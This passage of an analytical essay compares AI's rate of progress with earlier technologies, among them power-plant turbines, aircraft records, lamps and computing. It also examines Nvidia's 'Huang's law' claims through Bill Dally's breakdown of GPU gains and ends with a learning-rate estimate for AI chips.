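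Gordon's data can be used to divide the growth in plant capacity between spending and technology, as for AI. The average new plant of 1952–54 had a capacity of 184 MW, and its boilers and turbines cost $20.6 million. The averages for 1967–69 were 661 MW and $55.6 million. Capacity grew 3.6-fold and spending 2.7-fold, or about twofold after inflation. Each inflation-adjusted dollar therefore bought about 1.8 times as much capacity, which accounts for nearly half the growth on a logarithmic scale. In AI training runs, better chips account for about a quarter of the growth.

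The samples are small, and the split depends on whether the savings from larger units are attributed to invention or to a growing market. Market growth would be the explanation if manufacturers could always have built large units and were only waiting for utilities with enough customers. Gordon favours invention, because utilities in the late 1940s installed an average of two units in each new plant, and sometimes three or four. They would have bought one large unit instead if anyone had offered it at a lower cost per megawatt. Engineers at the time also attributed the increase in unit size to better steel and better designs.

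In January 1966, when efficiency had already stopped rising, manufacturers still expected the gains to continue. Westinghouse Engineer (1966), the house journal of a leading turbine maker, estimated that larger equipment had cut utilities' costs of buying and running equipment by 25 to 35% in 15 years, and predicted major technological changes.

Gordon's *Forward into the Past* (1992) used data from 1948 to 1987 to examine what had gone wrong. The fuel that a new plant needed to produce a unit of electricity fell by 20% between 1948–52 and 1963–67, then rose by 8% over the next 15 years. In Gordon's earlier figures, output per employee at new plants rose almost fivefold from the late 1940s to the late 1960s, then halved within a decade.

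To find the cause, Gordon's team telephoned the managers of plants with unusually many or few workers for their size. The managers' accounts suggested that the largest new units had reached a "technological frontier" of size, temperature and pressure. These units broke down in unexpected ways, and utilities had to hire more maintenance workers. Environmental rules also contributed, but less. The most advanced boilers, which ran at pressures above 3,200 pounds per square inch, fell from 30% of new installations in the late 1960s to 13% in 1977.

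Richard Hirsh, a historian of the electricity industry, calls this "technological stasis". In *Fifteen Years Later* (Hirsh, 2013), he traces it both to the hardware and to the behaviour of utility executives, engineers and manufacturers. The publisher's synopsis of his earlier book on the subject, on the bookseller Blackwell's website, adds that most managers did not recognise, or did not want to believe, how serious the technical problems were.

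For decades, better turbines had offset the industry's rising costs, but they no longer did when fuel prices jumped in 1973, and utilities had to charge more. Customers cut back, and growth in electricity consumption slowed from 7% a year, which had doubled consumption every decade, to about 2%. Forecasters were slow to give up the old trend. Ausubel and Marchetti recount in *Elektron* that in 1978 American officials expected the country to use 4,142 terawatt-hours of electricity in 1990, when it actually used 2,807.

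Utilities now had less reason to build large plants, and the plants cost more. Equipment for the average new plant cost about three times as much per megawatt in 1977–79 as it had ten years earlier, while overall prices nearly doubled. Pollution controls explain some of the increase. Units stopped getting bigger because bigger turbines no longer made electricity cheaper and utilities no longer needed as many of them.

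### Revenue and new abilities

The obvious objection to these precedents is that customers pay for AI, whereas taxpayers paid for accelerators. Epoch found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew more than ninefold over 2023 and 2024, or about 3x a year, not far below the 3.5x annual growth in training costs. If revenue keeps up with costs, companies can fund the next model without a legislature's approval.

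But utilities had paying customers too. Their revenue funded larger turbines while each new generation of turbines lowered the cost of electricity, but it did not keep turbines growing after the cost stopped falling. AI companies would face a similar problem if larger training runs stopped producing models that customers would pay more for.

Revenue doesn't yet cover all of the spending, either. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies must draw on savings, borrow or raise money from investors to keep building at the same pace. They are betting on future revenue, as the utilities were in the early 1970s.

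Another reply is that a larger AI model can often do things that a smaller one can't, whereas a turbine ten times as large produced the same electricity more cheaply. Accelerators were like AI in this respect, since Rossi describes each advance as opening new territory for discovery. But AI companies can sell the new abilities, which physicists couldn't do with the particles they found, so there is a stronger reason to keep scaling up AI than there was for turbines or accelerators.

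In 2024, Epoch estimated that about two thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade came from greater scale. If three quarters of the growth in scale was spending, then spending produced about half of the improvement, better chips about a sixth, and better methods the remaining third. This calculation is rough because the two estimates cover different years and models, but it suggests that spending has made models more capable.

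That helps to explain why companies spend so much, but higher spending is not itself technological improvement. The 1.49x a year for chips is comparable with the rates for solar panels or lamps. The 5x a year for training runs is comparable with growth in the energy of particle accelerators (1.47x a year) or the size of turbines (1.09x). Training runs have grown much faster than either, but accelerators kept up their pace for decades, while the current trend in language models dates from 2020.

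Gordon's question about turbines also applies to AI, and here the answer supports the view that AI's progress is exceptional. Dividing growth into money and chips assumes that anyone with enough money could have trained a model of today's size. But a developer must also connect the chips, power them, divide the work among them and keep the run going when some fail. According to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centre had the computing power of 80,000 H100 chips in August 2024. The record has since doubled every seven months and now equals 1.5 million H100s. Some of the engineering that makes such clusters usable is invention, as the metallurgy behind a 500 MW turbine was, but the calculation counts all the growth it made possible as spending. Technology's true share of the growth in training compute is therefore probably somewhat more than a quarter.

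## The claim that improvement rates cannot be compared across technologies

Sceptics argue that a rate of improvement, even with the effect of spending removed, means nothing outside its own technology. Chips gain transistors and batteries gain energy per kilogram, and sceptics say that gains measured in such different units can't be ranked by speed. If they are right, no rate for AI could show that it improves faster than earlier technologies. Magee and colleagues, who compare rates themselves, partly agree. They treat the unit of analysis and the choice of metric as problems to settle before making any comparison.

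### The choice of measure

The aircraft speed record rose by 6.1% a year from 1903 to 1976 and then stopped rising, so it averaged only about 4% a year from 1903 to 2006. Over that longer period, the distance record rose by about 12% a year, from 0.28 km to just under 41,500 km, according to Our World in Data. Passenger-miles per hour, the measure in the MIT data, grew by 13% a year from 1926 to 1975, partly because aircraft got bigger.

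The distance record's average growth rate also depends heavily on the starting date. The Wrights flew 279 metres in December 1903 and 39 km in October 1905, so about two fifths of the record's logarithmic growth came in its first two years. Starting in 1905 instead of 1903 lowers the average growth rate from 12% to 7% a year. The same change lowers the average for speed only from 6.1% to 5.9%.

Whether a technology seems to be improving at all can depend on the measure chosen. The blog Nintil argued in 2016 that technology in general had not stagnated, but it made an exception for aircraft speed. The distance record for aircraft, however, has doubled since 1976.

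Basnet and Magee report evidence that improvement rates can be compared across technologies. Across 73 measures of performance in 28 technology domains, rates differed widely between domains but not between measures of the same domain. Most of these measures are intensive, meaning they divide performance by a resource such as cost or weight. Speed and distance records are not, so an aircraft can break one by sacrificing other kinds of performance, as with the plane that set the distance record in 2006 carrying only one person.

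Even with an intensive measure, different data can give different rates. *Cross-domain comparison of quantitative technology improvement using patent derived characteristics* (Benson, 2014) reports that the energy a battery stores per kilogram improved by about 3.4% a year. The MIT dataset gives 7.0%, which shortens the doubling time from 20 years to 10. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) gives rates of 1.2 to 2.4% a year for hybrid corn, depending on the source of the yields. A twofold error could easily change the order of technologies in the middle of the ranking, but it would not make corn look as fast as processor chips, which improve at a k of 0.36.

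### The power problem

Performance and usefulness need not grow at the same rate. Suppose that the usefulness of a technology, U, depends on its measured performance, Q, raised to some power a:

U = c·Q^a

Taking logarithms gives ln U = ln c + a·ln Q, so if Q grows at a continuous rate k, usefulness grows at a·k. That is twice k when a = 2 and half of k when a = ½. A technology with k = 0.35 and a = ¼ therefore gains usefulness more slowly than one with k = 0.10 and a = 1.

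The same power law applies within engineering. As transistors get narrower, the number that fit on a given area rises with the square of the reduction in width. Narrower transistors also switch faster, so Basnet and Magee estimate that the computations per second in a given volume rise with at least the cube. If the number per area doubles every two years, the same engineering progress is 1.19x a year measured by width, 1.41x by number per area, and at least 1.68x by computation per volume.

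Performance depends on a lower power of size in blast furnaces than in transistors. As with boilers, a furnace's capacity depends on its volume and most of its cost depends on its surface area, so capacity per dollar rises only in proportion to width. Making a furnace 10% wider improves capacity per dollar by about 10%, while making transistors 10% narrower improves computation per volume by more than a third.

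This makes it surprising that different measures of the same domain improve at similar rates. In Basnet and Magee's model, the improvement rate is proportional to the exponent, so measures that depend on different powers of a transistor's width should improve at different rates. Either the measures in their data mostly share the same exponent, or other influences hide the difference.

The useful energy of particle accelerators grew as the square root of the energy on Livingston's chart, so it rose only 1.21x a year while the charted energy rose 1.47x.

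Often nobody knows the right exponent. Our World in Data says that the doubling of transistors in itself "does not directly matter in our lives", and looks instead at the speed, price and storage capacity of computers. Magee does not claim to measure usefulness. His preferred metrics count every technical improvement, however large or small its social and economic impact.

Usefulness may not follow a power law. In January 1962 a B-52 bomber flew 20,169 km without refuelling, slightly more than half the Earth's circumference. An aircraft with that range can reach any place on Earth, so the doubling of the record since then has added no destinations. Usefulness could also grow only with the logarithm of performance. Exponential growth in performance would then add the same amount of usefulness each year, and the percentage gain in usefulness would keep shrinking.

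### The boundary of the technology

A rate also depends on what counts as one technology. In the table that Barry and colleagues reproduce, incandescent lamps improve by 4.5% a year and light-emitting diodes (LEDs) by 36.2%, though a household can replace one with the other in the same socket.

The MIT researchers put them in separate domains because each relies on a different body of knowledge. In *Technology Structural Implications from the Extension of a Patent Search Method*, Benson and Magee (2014) deliberately leave the size of a domain open, so it can be as broad as semiconductors or as narrow as one industrial method of 3D printing. They doubt that anyone could draw a single map of all technology, and recommend choosing domain boundaries to suit the research.

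These boundaries are not arbitrary. Benson and Magee assigned about 500,000 patents to 28 domains, and only 2.9% of them fell into two. Of the 378 possible pairs of domains, 225 had no patents in common. But about 90% of the patents' citations went to patents outside their own domain. Much of the knowledge behind LEDs, the fastest-improving lighting technology, came from electronics. Benson and Magee found LED patents in the international patent class for semiconductor devices, which also contains processor chips and solar cells.

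If all lighting is treated as one technology, its rate of improvement depends on when the record ends. Suppose the best lamps improve at a k of 0.045 for 100 years and then, after LEDs overtake older lamps, at 0.362 for ten. The average k is 0.074 over the 110 years, but 0.045 if the record stops at the changeover. AI's rate also depends on how broadly the technology is defined. In the patent estimates, AI as a whole has a k of between 0.50 and 0.65, while text generation alone has a k of 1.96.

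### Scales that do not allow percentages

Percentage changes are meaningless on some scales. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens divided scales of measurement into four types, two of which matter here. A ratio scale has a true zero. Zero kilometres means no distance, and 20 km is twice 10 km in any unit. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is an increase of 100%, but the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68 degrees, is an increase of 36%.

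Chess ratings are an interval scale. Under the usual formula, a player rated D points above an opponent has expected odds of 10^(D/400) to 1, so a 200-point lead means odds of about 3.2 to 1. Only differences between ratings affect these odds. If the chess federation added 1,000 points to everyone's rating, nothing about the players would change, but a 200-point rise from 2,000 would become a 200-point rise from 3,000, which is an increase of 6.7% instead of 10%.

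An interval scale still allows some comparisons. A player who gains 50 points one year and 100 the next has improved twice as fast in the second year, wherever the zero lies. Such a scale can therefore show that progress is speeding up, but not that chess players improve faster than solar panels. Converting ratings into odds gives a ratio scale, so the odds of beating a fixed opponent do have a yearly multiple. The power problem then returns, because someone has to decide whether the odds, their square or their square root best represents playing strength.

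Scores with a ceiling cause another difficulty, because the size of an improvement depends on which quantity is measured. If a chip factory raises its share of working chips from 90% to 99%, the number of good chips rises 1.1x, the number of faulty ones falls tenfold, and the ratio of good to faulty rises 11x. The manufacturer cares most about the 1.1x rise in chips it can sell, while a customer who can't test the chips before installing them cares more about the tenfold fall in faults. After that, the share of good chips can rise by only about 1% more, although the number of faulty ones could still fall a thousandfold.

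### Functional measures

One reply to the sceptics is to measure what technologies do instead of how particular devices work. In 2008 Koh and Magee, in *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, extended this method from information technology to energy. They distinguish three operations (storing, moving and transforming) and apply them to information and energy. Adding matter gives nine functions. Benson and Magee place the 28 MIT domains in this grid:

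| | Information | Energy | Matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storing | Memory chips, magnetic and optical storage | Batteries, capacitors, flywheels | No domain measured |
| Moving | Cable, optical and wireless telecommunication | Electric power transmission | Aircraft |
| Transforming | Processors, computation, cameras, medical scanners, genome sequencing | Engines, motors, solar panels, wind turbines, fuel cells, lamps | Milling machines, 3D printing, photolithography, superconductivity |

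A record of how well a function is performed continues when one device replaces another, so the boundary between devices matters less. For energy, Koh and Magee assembled more than a hundred years of data on each of the three operations. They found exponential improvement without sudden jumps, even where a new technology displaced an old one. Information technology improved by 19 to 37% a year and energy technology by 3 to 13%. These ranges don't overlap, which is hard to explain if rates depend only on the chosen measure.

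The method works less well for energy. Koh and Magee found that suitable data and metrics were harder to obtain, and that rates varied more within each function. Rates in the MIT domains also vary more for energy than for information. Among technologies that transform information, magnetic resonance imaging improves fastest, at 47.5% a year, about three times the rate of the slowest, camera sensitivity, at 15.6%. Among those that transform energy, LEDs improve almost twelve times as fast as electric motors, which improve at 3.1% a year.

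AI belongs with the technologies that transform information, so computing is a better comparison for it than aircraft or lamps. But the grid puts computations, images and DNA bases in the same cell without a common unit, and the method doesn't define how many bases are equivalent to one image.

### Prices and hedonic indexes

Economists use prices to compare unlike things. A price per unit of service, such as the price of a lumen-hour of light, is less affected by the power problem if the units add up. Ten identical lamps give ten times as much light as one, so someone who can buy ten times as many lumen-hours for the same money can get everything that ten purchases used to provide. Speeds don't add up in this way, because two slow aircraft can't do the work of one fast one.

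A price per unit also includes costs that a purely technical measure leaves out. A reader of Nintil's post objected that a new car might use far less fuel but cost so much that it was a poor way to get to work. The reader added that even performance per dollar is an incomplete measure, since people may value each extra unit of performance less than the one before.

Most products have several qualities at once, and these change together. Hedonic price indexes deal with this by estimating how much buyers pay for each quality. For computers, a simple version fits the equation

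ln(price) = α + β·ln(speed) + γ·ln(memory) + δ

to many models sold in different years. The coefficients β and γ measure how strongly speed and memory raise the price, α is a constant, and δ takes a different value each year. The change in δ is the change in the logarithm of price for a computer of fixed speed and memory, so it gives the quality-adjusted price.

Suppose β is 0.8. Then, in any one year, a computer twice as fast as another with the same memory costs 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as much. If next year's model is twice as fast at the same price, the quality-adjusted price has fallen by 43%, and a dollar buys 1.74 times as much computer. Dividing speed by price would instead give an improvement of 2x. The coefficient β plays the role of the unknown power a, and market prices determine its value.

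But a market price reflects production costs and competition as well as usefulness, and the equation covers only the qualities that researchers chose to include. This is one reason the official price index for American computers fell so much more slowly than Nordhaus's cost of calculation. Hedonic methods also work poorly for a new ability, because no earlier product shows what buyers would have paid for it. Wilson (2001), in *Capital-Embodied Technological Change*, notes that economists have used hedonic results to measure improvements in machinery, "though not without controversy", and develops an alternative based on production instead of prices.

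### Five tests of a fair comparison

The sceptics' objections and the replies to them suggest five tests for comparing rates.

- **Ratio scale.** Both measures need a true zero and no nearby ceiling, or their percentages mean nothing.
- **Intensive measure.** Both should be intensive, so that a bigger budget doesn't look like better technology.
- **Constant quality.** One unit should represent the same thing at the start and end of the record. Plant breeders come close to this when they grow new and old varieties in the same trial. Barry and colleagues used the ratio of the two yields, which removes much of the effect of soil and weather.
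- **Same kind of frontier.** Records belong with records and averages with averages. In July 2026 an Airbus airliner flew 23,075 km on a test flight, little more than half the distance record.
- **Similar length of record.** A few years of one technology belong beside a few years of another. Singh and colleagues warn that short stretches of a noisy exponential can look like S-curves, which rise steeply and then flatten, although the flattening doesn't last. People also pay attention to AI's recent years because progress has been fast, so the fair counterpart is an earlier technology's best period of the same length.

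The table applies these tests to the main measures of AI progress. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. A task time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human.

| AI measure | Ratio scale | Intensive | Constant quality | Frontier | Length of record | Fair counterpart |
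|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | Yes | Yes | Yes, at a fixed numerical precision | Average | 3 years for the current rate | Cost of a calculation |
| Compute of the largest training runs | Yes | No | Yes | Record | 16 years | Accelerator energy, supercomputer speed |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Yes | Yes | Only for the same score on the same test | Record | About 10 years | Efficiency of lamps and power stations |
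| Effective compute | Yes | No | Partly | Record | About 10 years | None |
| Price of a fixed capability | Yes | Yes | Only if the score represents the same work | Record | 3 to 5 years | Cost per genome |
| Benchmark score in percent | No, it has a ceiling | No | Only while the test stays the same | Record | Often 1 to 3 years | None |
| ECI | No, it is an interval scale | No | Approximately | Record | A few years | None |
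| Task time horizon | Yes, in form | No | Depends on the tasks | Record | About 7 years | Aircraft records, loosely |

The sceptics are right that no measure in the table could rank AI as a whole against every earlier technology, but they are wrong if they reject every comparison.

The clearest comparison is between AI chips and earlier computers, because both are measured in computation per dollar and both figures describe typical machines rather than a single record. By this measure, AI hardware is not improving unusually fast. AI chips improve 1.49x a year, while computing averaged about 1.6x a year after 1945 and 2.1x in its best decade.

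The price of a fixed AI capability can be compared with the cost of sequencing a genome if a benchmark score represents roughly constant work. This condition matters a great deal, because estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 2.1x when adjusted for quality to 13x at a fixed score. Sequencing falls between them, having improved 4.3x a year in its best five years. Its quality wasn't perfectly constant either, since the later genomes were less complete. Requiring perfectly constant quality would rule out most of the historical record as well as AI.

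Algorithmic efficiency, like the efficiency of a lamp or a power station, measures how much result comes from a given input. It meets the requirement of constant quality only when measured at a fixed level of performance. Physics limits how much light a watt can produce, but nobody knows the minimum computation a given task requires.

Training compute is a total, so it should be compared only with other totals, such as accelerator energy. It grows about 5x a year, far faster than the speed of the fastest supercomputer grew between 1993 and 2006 (1.88x a year).

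Task time horizons are most comparable to the aircraft records, because both measure the best performance anyone has reached, whatever it cost. The growth rate of such a record can depend heavily on the chosen start date. Moving the start of the distance record by two years removed two fifths of its growth. A time horizon series that starts at a few seconds is sensitive in the same way.

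## Huang's law and the claim that AI chips outpace Moore's law

Computing hardware ordinarily improves about 1.49x a year in performance per dollar, but Nvidia, which sells most AI chips, describes much faster progress. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said since 2018 that Nvidia is outpacing Moore's law, and journalists call the pattern Huang's law.

### The claims from 2018 to 2026

Nvidia's main product is the graphics processing unit (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations at once. Engineers developed it for video games, and it turned out to suit neural networks. At Nvidia's 2018 conference, Huang said that the company's GPUs had made molecular simulations run 25 times as fast in five years, compared with only a tenfold gain under Moore's law. The tenfold figure is based on a doubling every 18 months, whereas Moore's two-year doubling would have given a 5.7-fold gain.

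Huang spoke of a "supercharged law", which Perry (2018) named after him in *Move Over Moore's Law, Make Way For Huang's Law*, an article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Huang argued that people should count advances in chip design, memory, connections and algorithms, as well as circuits on a chip.

The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* describes how the Wall Street Journal took up the name "Huang's law" in 2020. Journal columnist Christopher Mims wrote that the performance of AI chips more than doubles every two years, a rate that could be only slightly faster than Moore's law. In his data, performance grew much faster, rising 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, or 2.2x a year.

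In January 2025, Huang said that Nvidia's systems were "progressing way faster than Moore's Law", TechSpot reported. He put the gain over the previous decade at 1,000-fold. He said Nvidia's newest system was 30 to 40 times as fast as the earlier H100 chip at inference, which means running a trained model.

The claims made in 2026 are larger still. In NVIDIA's *Transcript* (2026) of his March keynote, Huang said that Moore's law "has run out of steam". He estimated that it would have made the generation after the H100 about 1.5 times as good, and said that generation instead produced 35 times as much AI output per watt. He said the analyst Dylan Patel had put the gain at 50 times. Andy730's *英伟达副总裁Ian Buck：从 Vera Rubin 平台看 Agentic AI 时代的算力演进*, a Chinese account of a talk by the NVIDIA vice president Ian Buck, gives gains of 10 to 30 times per generation. Buck said the only measure that matters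 is the number of tokens a data centre produces per megawatt.

| Year of claim | Claimed gain | What improved | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 25x in 5 years | Speed of molecular simulations | 1.9x |
| 2020 | 317x in 7.5 years | Peak speed of one chip | 2.2x |
| 2023 | 1,000x in 10 years | Peak speed of one chip | 2.0x |
| 2024 | 5,000x in 12 years | Peak speed of one GPU, now made of two chips | 2.0x |
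| 2026 | 35x in one generation | AI output per watt | 5.9x, if a generation lasts two years |
| 2026 | 40 million x in 10 years | Computation of a whole system | 5.8x |

The yearly rate of improvement for a single GPU has hardly changed since 2018. The newer claims are larger mainly because they cover whole systems and their software. The 40-million-fold gain, from a video in the keynote, is measured against a 2016 computer that contained eight GPUs and performed 170 trillion operations a second. One rack of Nvidia's 2026 system, Vera Rubin, contains 72 GPUs and performs 3.6 million trillion operations a second. That is 21,000 times as many operations, or about 2,400 times as many per GPU. The remaining factor of 1,900 must come from counting far more than one rack or from using another measure, and Nvidia didn't explain which in the keynote.

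The gain of 35x per watt is better evidence, because buying more chips doesn't by itself raise output per watt. But it applies to one kind of service, in which a large model has to respond quickly. Such a model must run on many closely connected chips, and Nvidia had raised the number it could connect this way from 8 to 72. In Huang's example of a data centre that divides its power equally among four services, from a free one to a premium one, revenue rose fivefold with the new generation.

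### Where the thousandfold gain came from

Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, broke down the thousandfold gain at an engineering conference in 2023. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, compared GPUs by the largest number of operations they can perform per second during inference. The K20X of 2012 managed 3.94 trillion and the H100 managed 4,000 trillion, an increase of 1,015-fold. Dally attributed it to number formats, complex instructions, the manufacturing process and sparsity, in that order:

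16 × 12.5 × 2.5 × 2 = 1,000

Most of these gains come from saving energy. A chip can get rid of only so much heat, so it can perform more operations per second if each one uses less energy.

The K20X stored each number in 32 bits (binary digits), with one for the sign, eight for the number's size and 23 for its digits (StatNano, 2023). Researchers found that neural networks are often just as accurate with less precise numbers, so Nvidia moved to 16 bits and then to 8. To multiply two numbers, a chip combines every bit of one with every bit of the other, so the energy grows with the square of the number of bits. Going from 32 bits to 16 cuts the energy to a quarter, and going to 8 cuts it to a sixteenth. Dally's figures agree with this rule, since multiplying two 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and multiplying two 8-bit ones takes 0.2, about a sixteenth as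 much.

Complex instructions reduce the overhead per operation. Before a GPU calculates anything, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and fetch the numbers, which takes about 30 picojoules. An instruction that multiplies two 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third performs two operations, which take only 1.5 picojoules. In 2017 Nvidia introduced an instruction that multiplies two four-by-four grids of numbers. Its 128 operations take 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. The total energy per operation therefore falls from 15.8 to 1.1 picojoules, or about 14-fold, close to Dally's factor of 12.5.

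Nvidia moved from what the industry calls 28-nanometre manufacturing technology to 5-nanometre, but this contributed only 2.5x. In *Heeding Huang's Law*, an article on Nvidia's blog, Merritt contrasts this with the previous generation of computer design, when engineers relied mainly on smaller and faster chips.

Sparsity means skipping multiplications by zero. Many of a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training, are close to zero. Developers can set two of every four weights to exactly zero and retrain the network so the others compensate. Nvidia's chips since 2020 can then skip half the multiplications. Without this preparation, the H100's peak is 2,000 trillion operations a second and the gain since 2012 is about 500-fold.

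In *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, Dally (2024) extended the comparison to the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion operations a second, about 5,000 times as many as the K20X. The factor for number formats rose to 32 because the B200 can use 4-bit numbers, and the factor for the process rose to 3. Dally added a factor of 2 because the B200 consists of two dies, or pieces of silicon, each as large as the factory's equipment can make. In *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) admitted that by using two dies "we kind of cheated a little bit". Energy efficiency rose only 1,250-fold over the 12 years between the two chips, or 1.8x a year. The remaining fourfold gain in speed came from giving each GPU more power.

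How much faster the B200 is than the H100 depends on how speed is defined. Peak speed rose fivefold, but it rose 2.5-fold when both chips use 8-bit numbers, and only 1.25-fold per die at that precision.

### Which gains can be repeated

| Source of gain | Factor by 2023 | Share of logarithmic gain | Factor by 2024 | Room for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | 16x | 40% | 32x | Two halvings, from 4 bits to 1 |
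| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 37% | 12.5x | About 1.1x |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5x | 13% | 3x | Slow further gains |
| Sparsity | 2x | 10% | 2x | Some, if networks stay accurate |
| Two dies in one GPU | None | None | 2x | Yes, but each doubling needs twice the silicon |
| Product | 1,000x | 100% | 4,800x | |

Number formats are the largest source of improvement and have the clearest limit. A number needs at least one bit, so the format can be halved only twice more after 4 bits. Those two halvings would give another 16x improvement if each cut the energy to a quarter, but only 4x if each gave 2x, as the step from 8 bits to 4 does in Dally's tally.

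Dally pointed out in 2026 that one bit is not a strict limit, because some codes store data in less than one bit per symbol on average. These codes work when the data are predictable, and they mainly reduce storage and data transfer.

Making even 4-bit numbers work took some ingenuity, because 4 bits allow only 16 different values. Nvidia's engineers treat rare extreme numbers as smaller than they are, so the 16 values can cover the common range more finely. They also give every group of 16 numbers its own scale, which adds half a bit per number. With these methods, 4-bit numbers come close to the accuracy that previously required about 6 bits.

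Complex instructions can add almost no further efficiency. Overhead now accounts for about 11% of the energy used by Nvidia's GPUs, so eliminating it would improve efficiency by only about 1.1x. Sparsity could in principle add more, since keeping one weight in eight instead of one in two would save another factor of four. But Dally recounted spending four or five years on designs for irregular patterns of zeros, most of which failed, before the two-in-four rule worked.

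Nvidia can also give more of a chip's area to AI. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, the B300 performs over 50% more 4-bit operations than the B200. Nvidia achieved this partly by replacing units for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific computing needs, with low-precision ones. It can do so only until the 64-bit units are gone.

Dally agrees that the easy gains are over, but still expects "a bunch of doublings". In 2024 he forecast another tenfold improvement in hardware efficiency from sparsity, number formats and moving less data. At the pace of the previous 12 years, that would take about four years.

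In 2020 the technology journalist Joel Hruska argued that eight years of data were too few to establish a law, and proposed checking again in 2030. The Chip Letter defends a weaker version of the claim, in which AI chips improve faster than Moore's law but by less each year. Dally's breakdown supports this version better than the original.

### Peak speed and component counts

Dally's 1,000x gain is about 30 times the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives over ten years, but Dally counted operations per second, while Moore counted components on a chip. The operations also changed, from arithmetic on 32-bit numbers in 2012 to arithmetic on 8-bit numbers by the end of the comparison.

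Earlier computers also gained speed faster than their chips gained components. In Nordhaus's data, the cost of a calculation fell about 1,600-fold between 1985 and 1995, which is more than Nvidia's gain over ten years. Nordhaus measured computation per dollar, whereas Nvidia's figure does not include the price of the chip.

Dally's figure of 2.5x for the process also understates what Moore's law contributed, because he estimated it from performance per watt, not from the number of transistors. According to Stratechery's *China Chips and Moore's Law*, the transistor density of chips from TSMC, which makes most of Nvidia's chips, rose from 16.6 million per square millimetre in 2011, at 28 nanometres, to 138.2 million in 2020, at 5 nanometres. This is an 8.3-fold increase, or 1.27x a year. Moore's law had slowed, but chips could still hold many more transistors, and Nvidia needed them to build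 the units that multiply whole grids of numbers. Hruska's first objection, that Huang's law can't exist independently of Moore's law, is therefore stronger than the 2.5x suggests.

Lower precision is a real improvement if a network works equally well with 8-bit numbers. But a comparison with earlier computers must use either the same precision throughout or the same completed task.

At the same precision, progress in AI chips looks ordinary. Epoch AI's series for 16-bit arithmetic, which The Chip Letter quotes, shows performance growing 32% a year from 2008 to 2025. That is 16-fold in ten years, half the gain expected under Moore's law. Nvidia's best chips improved faster. Their 16-bit speed without sparsity rose from 125 trillion operations a second on the V100 of 2017 to 1,000 trillion on the H100 of 2022, or about 1.5x a year. Measured from the P100 of 2016, which lacked the grid instructions,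 the rate is 1.9x a year.

Nvidia's case is stronger when chips are measured on completed tasks. MLPerf is a set of standard tests in which companies train the same neural networks on their own hardware. Dally reported that Nvidia's results improved by up to 6.7x in two and a half years, or 2.1x a year, as it moved from the A100 to the H100. Better software alone made the A100 up to 2.5 times as fast. These are the best results among several tests, and they too ignore price, but they show that the gains extend beyond theoretical peak speed.

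Peak arithmetic speed is a poorer guide to how fast a chip generates text. A language model produces one token at a time, and for each token the chip reads the model's weights from memory. When the chip serves few users at once, its arithmetic units are idle most of the time. From the H100 to the B200, peak arithmetic speed rose fivefold, but memory speed rose 2.4-fold, from 3.4 to 8 terabytes a second.

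### Performance per dollar

Huang's law does not cover price, and newer chips cost more. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, notes that Nvidia tends to price its GPUs by their value to the buyer, and estimates that the Rubin generation might cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell, the generation of the B200. In March 2026 Huang projected that Rubin would generate about five times as much revenue as Blackwell from the same power. If both figures are right, buyers would earn about as much revenue per dollar spent on Rubin chips as on Blackwell chips.

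Epoch AI's figure of 1.49x a year accounts for price. For each quarter since 2023, Epoch calculated how much performance the average dollar spent on AI chips bought, in constant 2025 dollars. The average is weighted by spending, so a new chip raises it only when people buy that chip in quantity. If half of all spending moves to a chip that offers three times as much performance per dollar, the average doubles.

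This is why performance per dollar roughly doubled in one jump, when buyers moved to Blackwell. Because there have been so few changes of generation, the yearly rate depends heavily on the period measured. A doubling over two years is 1.41x a year, and over three years it is 1.26x.

The price of a given amount of computation can also rise. Huang told the 2026 conference that the cloud price of Nvidia's Ampere chips, then about six years old, was rising. Demand exceeded supply, as it did when a shortage of silicon stopped the fall in solar prices.

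### A learning rate for AI chips

Wright's law can help show whether AI chips improve quickly because the technology is unusual or because production is growing fast. The estimate below is an original calculation from two of Epoch's figures, not a published result.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. If performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, the price of a unit of performance falls each year to 1/1.49, or 0.67, of its previous value. If cumulative output grows at the same rate as quarterly sales, then

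b = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.40 / 0.92 = 0.44

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−0.44) = 26%

The price of computation on AI chips therefore falls by about 26% with each doubling of output, a learning rate between those of solar panels (about 20%) and transistors (35%).

The two growth rates cover different periods. The price series starts in 2023, when the computing power sold grew about sixfold. Including that year raises average annual growth over the three years to about 3.3x and lowers the learning rate to 20%, the same as solar's. Both estimates of the learning rate use about three years of data and include only one large change of chip generation, whereas solar's rate uses more than four decades of data. Both also use prices, which include Nvidia's profit, so if its margins widened, the cost of making the chips fell faster than their price.

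A deeper problem is that the calculation measures output in units of computation. If buyers spent the same amount every year, a 1.49x gain in performance per dollar would raise the computation sold by 1.49x. Output would then grow as fast as price fell, giving a learning rate of 50% even if no one had learned anything from production. Using spending as a rough count of chips avoids this problem. Spending has grown about 1.7x a year since 2024, which gives a learning rate of about 40%. Solar's learning rate has a milder form of the same problem because it counts watts instead of panels, and panels also became more efficient.

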